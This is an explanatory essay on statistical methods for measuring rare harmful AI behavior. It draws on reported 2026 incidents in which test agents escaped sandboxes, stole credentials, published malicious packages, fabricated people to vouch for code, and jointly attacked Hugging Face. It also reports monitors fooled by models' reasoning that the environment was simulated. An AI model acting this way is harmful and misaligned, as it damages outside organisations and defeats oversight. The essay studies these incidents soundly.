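People can't read enough conversations to find many one-in-10,000 events, so developers have another model do most of the reading and flag harmful conversations. This detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

Suppose a detector with 95 percent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 95 of the harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, for a total of about 1,095 flags. Counting every flag as a harmful conversation would give a rate about eleven times the true one, even though the detector classifies about 99.9 percent of conversations correctly.

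Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity and p the flagged share of the traffic. The flags consist of real cases and false alarms:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

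With the numbers above, this is (0.001095 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.999 + 0.95 − 1), or about 0.0001. This answer is right because the example assumes that the developer knows both error rates exactly. In practice, the developer estimates them from a calibration set, a collection of conversations that people have labeled.

For rare behavior the correction subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size, here a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent from a flagged share of 0.1095 percent. A tiny mistake in the false-positive rate then makes a huge difference:

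| False-positive rate used in the correction | Corrected estimate of harmful conversations per million |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 627 |
| 0.09% | 205 |
| 0.10% (the true value) | 100 |
| 0.11% | −5 |
| 0.15% | −427 |

A calibration set with 10,000 harmless conversations would contain about ten false alarms on average, but five or fifteen would not be surprising. The top and bottom rows of the table use those two counts. People would have to label about 400,000 harmless conversations to reduce the standard error of the false-positive rate to half the rate of harm. Errors in the sensitivity matter far less. Using 80 percent instead of 95 gives an estimate of 119 per million. Even if the false-positive rate and the sensitivity were known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 170 per million.

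*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for calibration error and a way to divide the labeling work that makes the interval as narrow as possible. For behavior this rare, nearly all the labels should go to harmless conversations.

Researchers have also run into impossible values at much higher rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human peer review, set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged share fell below the judge's false-positive rate of 3.2 percent. That rate was based on three errors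 in 94 labeled pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 9 percent. Replacing a negative estimate with zero is defensible, but a reader may take the zero as a finding that nothing happened.

A weak judge also makes the formula's denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. The paper also considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the harmful share in the human-labeled sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's flag rate in the large sample and its flag rate in the human-labeled one. The analyst picks λ to minimize the variance. This avoids subtracting a separately estimated false-positive rate, but it helps only to the extent that flags correlate with real harm. In the million-conversation example, where 91 percent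 of flags are false, the best λ would cut the variance by about 8 percent, the same reduction as reading 9 percent more conversations by hand.

### Reading the flags

A simpler remedy is to have someone read all 1,095 flagged conversations, which would take perhaps two or three weeks. The reader would find the 95 real cases and discard the rest, so the false-positive rate would no longer matter. Dividing 95 by the sensitivity of 0.95 gives an estimated total of 100 real cases, including those that weren't flagged.

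The detector missed five harmful conversations among the 998,905 it did not flag, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would almost certainly contain none of the five. Evaluators therefore have to estimate its sensitivity from conversations already known to be harmful, for instance from user complaints or replays. These are likely to be more blatant than the ones a detector misses, which would make the estimate too high.

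*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI judge detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents handling customer transactions in live service. In one data set the judge flagged nothing at all. No correction can help there, because when the flag rate p is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. The researchers concluded that a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate, which seems right. Their other conclusion, that any rate above zero from such a judge must be an undercount, holds only if the misses outnumber the false alarms, and for rare behavior they often don't.

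Comparisons are easier than absolute rates. If one detector reads two sets of conversations, A and B, with the same error rates on both, then

p_A − p_B = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)(θ_A − θ_B).

A developer who compares two sets of data with the same detector doesn't have to subtract the false-positive rate, so they may be able to show that a behavior became more common without being able to say how common it is. But if the detector makes more errors on one set than on the other, those errors may account for the difference. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two sides of a comparison separately and got an interval that included zero. In another of its comparisons, changing seven of the 600 labels would have removed the difference.

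### Distress in real conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates from the company's own traffic that about 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message figure uses a wider definition, so the two can't be combined to work out how many such messages each person sent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages.

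These are exposures, since they describe what users wrote. To learn how often ChatGPT responded badly, one needs the rate of undesired responses within those conversations. OpenAI gave several figures for that, none of which is quite the one needed:

- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that the new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The undesired rates were therefore 9 and 23 percent.
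- Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.
- In real traffic, the rate of undesired responses fell by an estimated 65 percent.

Multiplying 0.05 percent by 9 percent, which gives 45 bad responses per million messages, is not a reliable way to estimate the rate in real use. OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warned that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The 65 percent reduction does describe real traffic, but it is a relative change, so it could be a fall from 20 to 7 percent or from 0.2 to 0.07 percent.

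OpenAI also cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the exposure figures significantly, and that the estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. A footnote compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI said it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The announcement did not give the detector's error rates. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of users, two-thirds of the 0.15 percent would be false alarms. The human labels are uncertain too, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a response was desirable.

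*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked more broadly at harmful patterns, using an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million consumer interactions with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. It estimated that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that it could leave the user with a badly false picture of the world. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user.

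The researchers counted actual disempowerment separately from potential disempowerment and found it less often. The risk varied greatly by subject. Software development made up about 40 percent of interactions and carried minimal risk. If it contributed no cases, the reality-distortion rate in the remaining traffic would be about one in 800. An investigator examining an incident from a conversation about a user's relationship or health should therefore use a baseline from those subjects. The sample covers one week and one company's users, so its rates may not apply to another product.

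### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for anything similar. The records did not include customers' conversations, but the search raised every problem described so far. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had found three incidents involving six runs.

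All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

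Per run, the rate was

6 / 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500.

Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate, to 1 in 47,000. If the six runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the rate per run would extend from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs weren't independent: four came from one exercise with the same unlucky company name.

The bigger question is whether all 141,006 runs belong in the denominator. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. A model in a sealed environment can't attack an outside company, so its run is no evidence of restraint. Anthropic did not report how many of the runs had a live connection. The rate among connected runs would be 1 in 233 if there were 1,400 of them, and 1 in 10 if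 there were only 60.

The 1 in 23,500 figure is a reasonable measure of the danger the testing program posed to outsiders, because it includes the chance that an environment was misconfigured, but it is a poor measure of what the models do when they find an open connection. Neither figure describes Claude as the public uses it, because the tests ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

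In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to the test software and the way the tests were run than to misalignment in the models. It said the models had followed instructions and mistakenly treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise. The company also said its most recent model had stopped on its own, but cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

### What the follow-ups changed

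Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) moved away from that explanation. It still partly blamed the misleading setup, but it also named two failures in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted evidence that it was on the real internet in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had also found other misconfigured test environments that its models had used, though without compromising any outside system.

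According to the August post, the incidents had gone unnoticed because Anthropic had monitored only some high-risk tests as they ran, and had generally run automated reviews on just a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is useful for estimating how often a common behavior occurs, but it can easily miss a handful of events. A random 10 percent sample would have had only a 47 percent chance of including any of the six runs. Anthropic could not rely on complaints either, because neither of the two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

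On September 9, Anthropic reported that the July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. The total rose to seven runs. Correcting for labeling errors would not have revealed the missed transcripts, because they had been left out of the sample of 141,006. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that a regulatory duty to report incidents begins only when the company knows about them, which in this case was not until August.

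The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is 1 in 69 million, which makes the behavior look almost 3,000 times rarer than it did in July, even though the only change in the numerator was an additional incident.

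Finding all four known incidents is only limited evidence that the search was sensitive. Under the exact formula behind the rule of three, four successes out of four are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47 percent. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others, particularly if the people who designed the search had them in mind.

Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the old transcripts and found that the monitor's sensitivity varied widely between incidents. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, which the company considered the most worrying. A sensitivity figure averaged over the incidents would have been wrong for both. The monitor treated Mythos 5's activity as allowed because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When the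 researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

### Running the incidents again

The September assessment also included replays from chosen points in three of the four incidents, with another Claude model simulating the tool results where a replay lasted several turns. The replays changed the meaning of July's most reassuring finding, that the internal research model had recognized a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs, so stopping had been the unusual outcome. The model might still have stopped later. A 5.5 percent chance in every ten actions would add up to 43 percent over a hundred if each decision were independent of the last, but Anthropic did not know whether that was so.

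By contrast, the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation was typical. When the researchers replayed the stretch in which it had tried to work out whether the internet was real, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

Opus 4.7 engaged the real company's system in 69 percent of replays. A domain record showing an established business made little difference (67 percent), which fits the model's reasoning, where it had already described the target as real. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 percent, nearly all of it read-only browsing, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Strong hints that the internet was real made it more likely to write that the target might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. Only a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from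 uploading the package by the original route.

The percentages depend heavily on what the grader counts. Starting from the same point in the Mythos 5 transcript, the model went ahead on its next turn about 77 percent of the time in one experiment and acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of five-turn continuations in another. Anthropic therefore trusted comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates from a single AI grader.

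The researchers also built simulated versions of the scenario and ran them from the beginning, so the model did not start from a transcript in which the harm was already under way. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively. Mythos 5 also tried to break out in 59 percent of runs on ordinary coding and data tasks that could not be finished without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, so the behavior was not confined to hacking exercises.

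An 82 percent rate and a rate of 1 in 23,500 can both be correct. The 82 percent comes from exercises with no legitimate solution, run by an automated auditor that was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, and it is probably higher than a fixed environment would give. Another complication is that the models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that something about the environment was fake, and in these tests they were right. Anthropic also did not know how often comparable conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in deployment, so nobody can convert the 82 percent into a rate for real use.

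## What sets the harmful cases apart from the harmless ones?

An investigator can test whether impossible tasks or unclear permissions contribute to harm without knowing how often they arise in deployment. The investigator compares the harmful runs with a modest sample of harmless ones, which epidemiologists call a case-control study. If impossible tasks are much more common in the harmful runs, that is a reason to suspect that they contribute to harm.

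### Starting from the harm

To learn whether smoking causes lung cancer, researchers can follow smokers and non-smokers for years and count the cancers in each group. Most people in both groups stay healthy, so the study has to be very large. A case-control study instead starts with people who already have the disease, adds a sample of comparable people who don't, and counts how many in each group smoked.

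Suppose the fever-medicine assistant handles a million conversations about children's doses. (The figures are again invented.) In 200 of them it recommends an adult dose, and the developer has found all 200. These are the cases. For controls, an investigator draws 800 conversations at random from the other 999,800, then checks all 1,000 for a search result listing adult doses:

| | Cases | Controls |
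|---|---|---|
| Adult-dose page | 120 | 80 |
| No such page | 80 | 720 |

The odds that a case had the page are 120 to 80, or 1.5. For a control they are 80 to 720, or one-ninth. Dividing 1.5 by one-ninth gives an odds ratio of 13.5. By contrast, a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the whole million would probably have included no wrong dose.

The statistician Jerome Cornfield explained what such a ratio means in *A Method of Estimating Comparative Rates from Clinical Data* (1951). Let A and B be the numbers of harmful conversations with and without the page in the full million, and let C and D be the same for harmless ones. If the investigator samples a fraction f of the harmful conversations and a fraction g of the harmless ones, the odds ratio in the sample is

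(fA / fB) ÷ (gC / gD) = (A / B) ÷ (C / D).

The sampling fractions cancel, so the sample estimates the odds ratio in the full million. When harm is rare, nearly all conversations are harmless with or without the page, so the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. In this example, a wrong dose is about 13.5 times as likely when the page is among the results.

Because the fractions cancel, the odds ratio doesn't measure how common wrong doses are. In the table, 120 of the 200 conversations with the page went wrong, but that 60 percent depends on how many controls were chosen. With 8,000 controls instead of 800, it would have been about 13 percent.

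An investigator who knows the sampling fractions can recover the real rates. Here each control stands for about 1,250 harmless conversations, so the 80 controls with the page represent 100,000. The risk of a wrong dose is therefore about 0.12 percent with the page and 0.009 percent without it. King and Zeng (2001), two political scientists who studied wars, give the equivalent correction for logistic regression in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds from several features at once. The correction leaves every coefficient alone except the intercept, from which it subtracts

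ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))],

where τ is the share of cases in the full pool and ȳ is their share in the sample. If the cases come from user complaints, nobody knows τ, and the investigator has to make do with the odds ratio.

Most of the difficulty is in picking the controls. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder et al., 1992) starts from the study base, the pool that produced the cases. A control should be a conversation that would have become a case if it had gone wrong. If the investigator drew controls from all the assistant's traffic, most would be about recipes or homework, and perhaps one in 1,000 would contain a page of adult doses. The odds ratio would then rise from 13.5 to about 1,500, mainly because people who ask about recipes don't get pages about medicine.

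Wacholder and colleagues also require investigators to deal with confounding, which occurs when something else is associated with both the feature and the harm. If the page appears mostly in long conversations, and long conversations go wrong more often for other reasons, the page will seem more harmful than it is. Comparing long conversations only with other long ones removes that problem, but the study can then no longer measure the effect of length.

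Their third requirement is comparable accuracy, meaning that harmful and harmless cases are examined equally well. A reviewer who knows that a transcript ends in a wrong dose will search it for a cause, but will skim a harmless transcript. With AI transcripts, this is easy to prevent by cutting each one off just before the reply in question and shuffling the cases in with the controls.

A few controls per case are enough for most purposes. When a feature has little effect, one control per case gives about half the precision that an unlimited supply would, and four give about 80 percent. Beyond four, the investigator gains more from finding another case than from adding controls.

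### The flights without damage

Leaving out the controls can hide a cause altogether. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers and managers argued about whether the cold made the launch unsafe. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The forecast was about 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The group looked only at the seven flights with damage, which had taken off at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to explain it.

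The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, added the flights without damage. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights, and all 16 undamaged ones had launched at 66°F or above:

| Launch temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 16 percent of the warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that those four would all be among the seven damaged flights is 35 in 8,855, or 0.4 percent. That figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the cutoff between cold and warm flights was chosen after seeing the data.

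*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used all 23 flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. The estimate was 13 percent or more at 31°F, and about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. Because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, the exact figure for that temperature deserves little trust, but the data available before the launch did show that the risk rose as the temperature fell.

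An AI company that reads only flagged transcripts is in the same position as the people in that meeting. Suppose half the harmful conversations are short and half are long, while 99 percent of the harmless ones are short. Long conversations are then more likely to be harmful, but the company can't see this without counting the harmless conversations too.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is small enough to work through by hand. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times, using seven models and two versions of the network. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried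 to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, so this was strictly a near miss. For the calculation, a case is any run with an unsanctioned action, whether or not it hurt anyone.

AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine as the number of Mythos 5 runs involved. Nine and one make ten, so the other five models had none:

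| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Other runs | Risk per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 | 34 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 34 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% |
| All | 10 | 112 | 8.2% |

The exact 95 percent interval is 10 to 36 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.07 to 15 percent for Sol. For the other five models together, the data rule out a risk above about 7 percent.

Comparing Mythos 5 with the other six models gives an odds ratio of

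(9 / 1) ÷ (34 / 78) = 20.6,

with a rough 95 percent interval of 2.5 to 170. The risk ratio is lower, at 16.5, because a behavior that occurs in a fifth of runs isn't rare.

Now suppose that AISI had had time to read only 20 of the 112 harmless runs. A random draw would contain about six Mythos 5 runs and 14 others, for an odds ratio of

(9 / 1) ÷ (6 / 14) = 21.

The interval widens only a little, to between 2.2 and 205. The odds ratio would also vary by chance, since about four draws in five would include between four and eight Mythos 5 runs, giving an odds ratio from 36 with four runs to 13.5 with eight. The investigators would have reached the same conclusion from any of these figures, after reading 30 transcripts instead of 122. Both intervals are wide because only one case came from another model, and adding controls can't fix that.

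In the small sample, nine of the 15 Mythos 5 runs (60 percent) are cases. Each control represents 112/20 = 5.6 harmless runs, so the six Mythos 5 controls represent 33.6. The corrected risk is 9/(9 + 33.6), or 21 percent, almost exactly the figure from all 122 runs.

The result also depends on what counts as a case. In a separate post on cheating, which it defines in terms of out-of-scope actions, AISI reports that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. A definition that broad might leave few harmless runs to serve as controls. Limiting cases to actions against real outsiders keeps the cases and controls distinct.

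Nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong and 34 didn't, and since the model was the same, it can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is a mistake in the prompts. According to AISI, some of the harmful runs had a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI adds that in some runs the agent acted this way even with the right instructions. To judge whether the faulty prompt mattered, we also need to know how many of the harmless runs had it. For example, if six of the nine harmful runs and eight of the 34 harmless ones had it, the odds ratio would be 6.5, and the prompt would be a strong candidate for the cause. If 23 of the harmless runs had it instead, the odds ratio would be about 1, and the prompt would have made no visible difference.

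### Runs that influenced each other

All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but AISI found that they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material. Later agents found and used them.

If six of the nine Mythos 5 cases arose only because the agent came across something an earlier run had left behind, excluding them would leave three cases in 37 runs. The odds ratio against the other models would fall to 6.9, with an interval from 0.7 to 68. Because that interval includes 1, the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models could be due to chance. AISI's post describes most of the behavior as a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so the number of independent cases may well be small.

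Sampling 20 controls does not fix this, because the nine cases are still in the sample and still linked. It can also add a new error if some controls finished before the first message appeared. The agents in those runs could not have read the message, so the runs are poor controls for one whose agent could. For each case, the investigator should draw controls from runs that were under way at the same time. The investigator should also record whether the agent in each run found material from another run, so that this can be studied as a feature in its own right.

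### Conditions that every run shared

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. AISI cautions in its post that the public does not get models in this form. In its first statement, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic emphasized the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and missing filters.

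This is right as a warning against applying the 21 percent to ordinary use, but it doesn't explain the difference between models. The agents that did no harm, including those in all 44 runs of the other five models, also had an open network and no filters. Those models may have been less capable of mounting such an attack, but the test conditions alone can't account for the gap.

The same fact limits what the critics can conclude. If every case and every control has a feature, its odds ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. All 122 runs lacked the filters, so they can't show how much the missing filters contributed. Measuring that would require runs with the filters on.

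In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider who had nothing to do with the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 percent or less for the other four models. The incident was therefore not just the result of one badly configured challenge. But the filters were off again and every task was a cyber challenge, so the study does not answer the objection about ordinary use.

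The ratio between the two models' rates of misbehavior changed less than the rates themselves. Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as Sol to misbehave in the original incident and about nine times as likely in the simulations, while its own rate nearly tripled. The definitions of misbehavior differ, since the simulations counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. The simulations also began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which may have pushed the models toward desperate measures.

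AISI's post listed the lack of an explicit instruction against using the internet this way as a contributing factor. In the follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code, using a summary of its earlier work like those that long-running agents use to save space. When they added 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. An instruction would therefore probably have prevented most but not all of the harm, and correct information alone would not have been enough. These restarts begin with an attack already in progress, so they can't show how often an instruction at the outset would have stopped one from starting.

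The harmless runs in the simulations were also of two kinds. When Opus 5 or Sol held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 held back, the reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. An investigator who put both kinds in one control group might conclude that the harmful runs differed in having easier access to accounts. That would be true, but it would hide the fact that many agents in the control group had been willing to attack. Recording why each control run was harmless avoids this mistake, as far as a model's written reasoning can be trusted.

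Later models did much better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 percent of runs. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models would also behave better when they didn't suspect a test.

Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. Without the same percentage for runs in which the model did not attack, we can't tell whether attacks are less common when a model reasons this way.

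Mythos 5 made a similar error about the maintainer. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that he or she was a planted character, citing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and a profile that mentioned AI tools. Järviniemi and colleagues rejected these arguments because plenty of real developers have both. In case-control terms, a feature equally common among real people and planted characters has an odds ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way.

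### Comparing a run with itself

Runs differ in many ways that an investigator may not think to record. Malcolm Maclure's *The Case-Crossover Design* (1991) addresses this problem by using each case as its own control. Maclure wanted to know what triggers heart attacks. Knowing that a patient exerted themselves in the hour before an attack means little without knowing how often they usually do, so the design compares that hour with other times in the same patient's life. Age, genes and long-standing habits can't distort the comparison because they are the same on both sides.

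Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997) applied this method to phones and car crashes in *Association between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*. They used billing records for 699 drivers who had been in a collision. In the ten minutes before the collision, 170 drivers had used their phones, and 37 had done so at the same time on the previous day. These counts include 13 drivers who used their phones both times. Drivers who did the same thing both times don't help estimate the effect, so the comparison is between the 157 who used the phone only before the crash and the 24 who used it only on the previous day. The odds ratio is 157/24, or about 6.5.

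Some of those drivers had not been on the road the day before, so they could not have crashed then. The denominator problem therefore arises even when the periods being compared are only ten minutes long. Correcting for it lowered the estimate to 4.3.

For an AI agent, the equivalent is to compare the steps just before the harmful action with an earlier stretch of the same run. Suppose an investigator checks 40 harmful runs for a blocked path, such as a refused login, in the ten steps before the first harmful action and in ten earlier steps. If 22 runs had a blocked path only in the later stretch and four only in the earlier one, the odds ratio is 22/4 = 5.5. The model, the prompt and the task can't explain this difference, since they didn't change during the run.

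The passage of time can set them apart, because late steps differ from early ones in every long run, harmful or not. In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each turn and found that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. In 1995, Samy Suissa proposed the case-time-control design, which corrects for the effect of time by making the same early-late comparison in runs without harm. If blocked paths were twice as common in the later stretch of those runs, the agent's figure of 5.5 would fall to 2.75.

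Language models also violate Maclure's condition that a cause's effects should fade, as a heart recovers from a sprint. A blocked path or a mistaken belief stays in the model's context for the rest of the run, so the earlier stretch used for comparison may also have contributed to the harm. The comparison works best for causes that come and go, such as a temporary server error, and replay is better for the rest.

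Studies that film ordinary drivers use a similar design. Cameras record months of driving, and researchers compare the seconds before each crash with short samples of normal driving, called baseline epochs. For the 100-Car Study, Klauer and colleagues (2006) drew 20,000 six-second epochs, taking more from cars that had been in more crashes and near-crashes. This sampling partly matches the baseline drivers to the drivers who crashed, but it overrepresents crash-prone drivers, so the baseline can't show how the average person drives.

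A later and larger study, *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus et al., 2016), found some visible distraction in about 68 percent of crashes and about 52 percent of baseline epochs, which gives an odds ratio of about 2. Distraction still matters, but much less than one would conclude from the crash figure alone.

AI companies could easily copy this. A developer could keep a small random sample of ordinary agent steps, labeled for features such as blocked paths or unclear permissions, so that the controls would be ready before anyone knew what the next incident would be. The sample would also show how often those features occur in deployment.

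### How METR and Redwood got their transcripts

Case-control comparisons played no visible part in the main findings of the big 2026 inquiries, and it is unclear whether anyone has made them for AI incidents. Investigators mostly read the harmful runs, replayed them or built new tests. How they selected transcripts still determines which rates their findings can support, as the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows.

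In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many communicated through an improvised message board and together attacked Hugging Face. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

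They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. These transcripts show how the attack worked and how the agents reasoned. But because of how they were selected, nearly all of them involve agents that took part in the attack, so they can't be used to estimate how readily agents join.

After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by searching for contact with the message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in total. An agent could contact the board without joining the attack, so the second set includes both agents that joined and agents that didn't. Roughly 1,200 agents participated on the board, and about 700 of them, or 58 percent, joined the attack.

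Even 58 percent understates how readily the agents joined, because it counts some that had stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 percent took part. Those 533 are the better denominator because they had a real opportunity to join.

The board set also allows a rough comparison of models. It contains 1,074 transcripts from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that about 5 percent of the 700 attackers, or around 35, were Sol. On those figures, 29 percent of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 62 percent of the research model's agents, an odds ratio of about 4. The inputs are rounded, and the gap could be due to when the agents were running rather than to the models themselves.

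Neither set can show how often ExploitGym agents joined the attack in general. The 700 would be 3.5 percent of the runs if there were 20,000, and 1.2 percent if there were 60,000. OpenAI withheld some of the quantitative detail about the launch as a trade secret. The transcripts also cannot show that contact with the board led agents to attack, because every agent in the second set had contact. Showing that would require a sample of agents that never found the board.

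For one suspected cause, impossible tasks, an existing estimate can replace that sample. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat, and so found the board, had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If 80 percent of the agents on the board had such a task (an invented figure) and the share among all runs was 35 percent, the odds ratio would be about 7. This comparison doesn't require reading any harmless transcripts, but it assumes that OpenAI assigned the tasks evenly.

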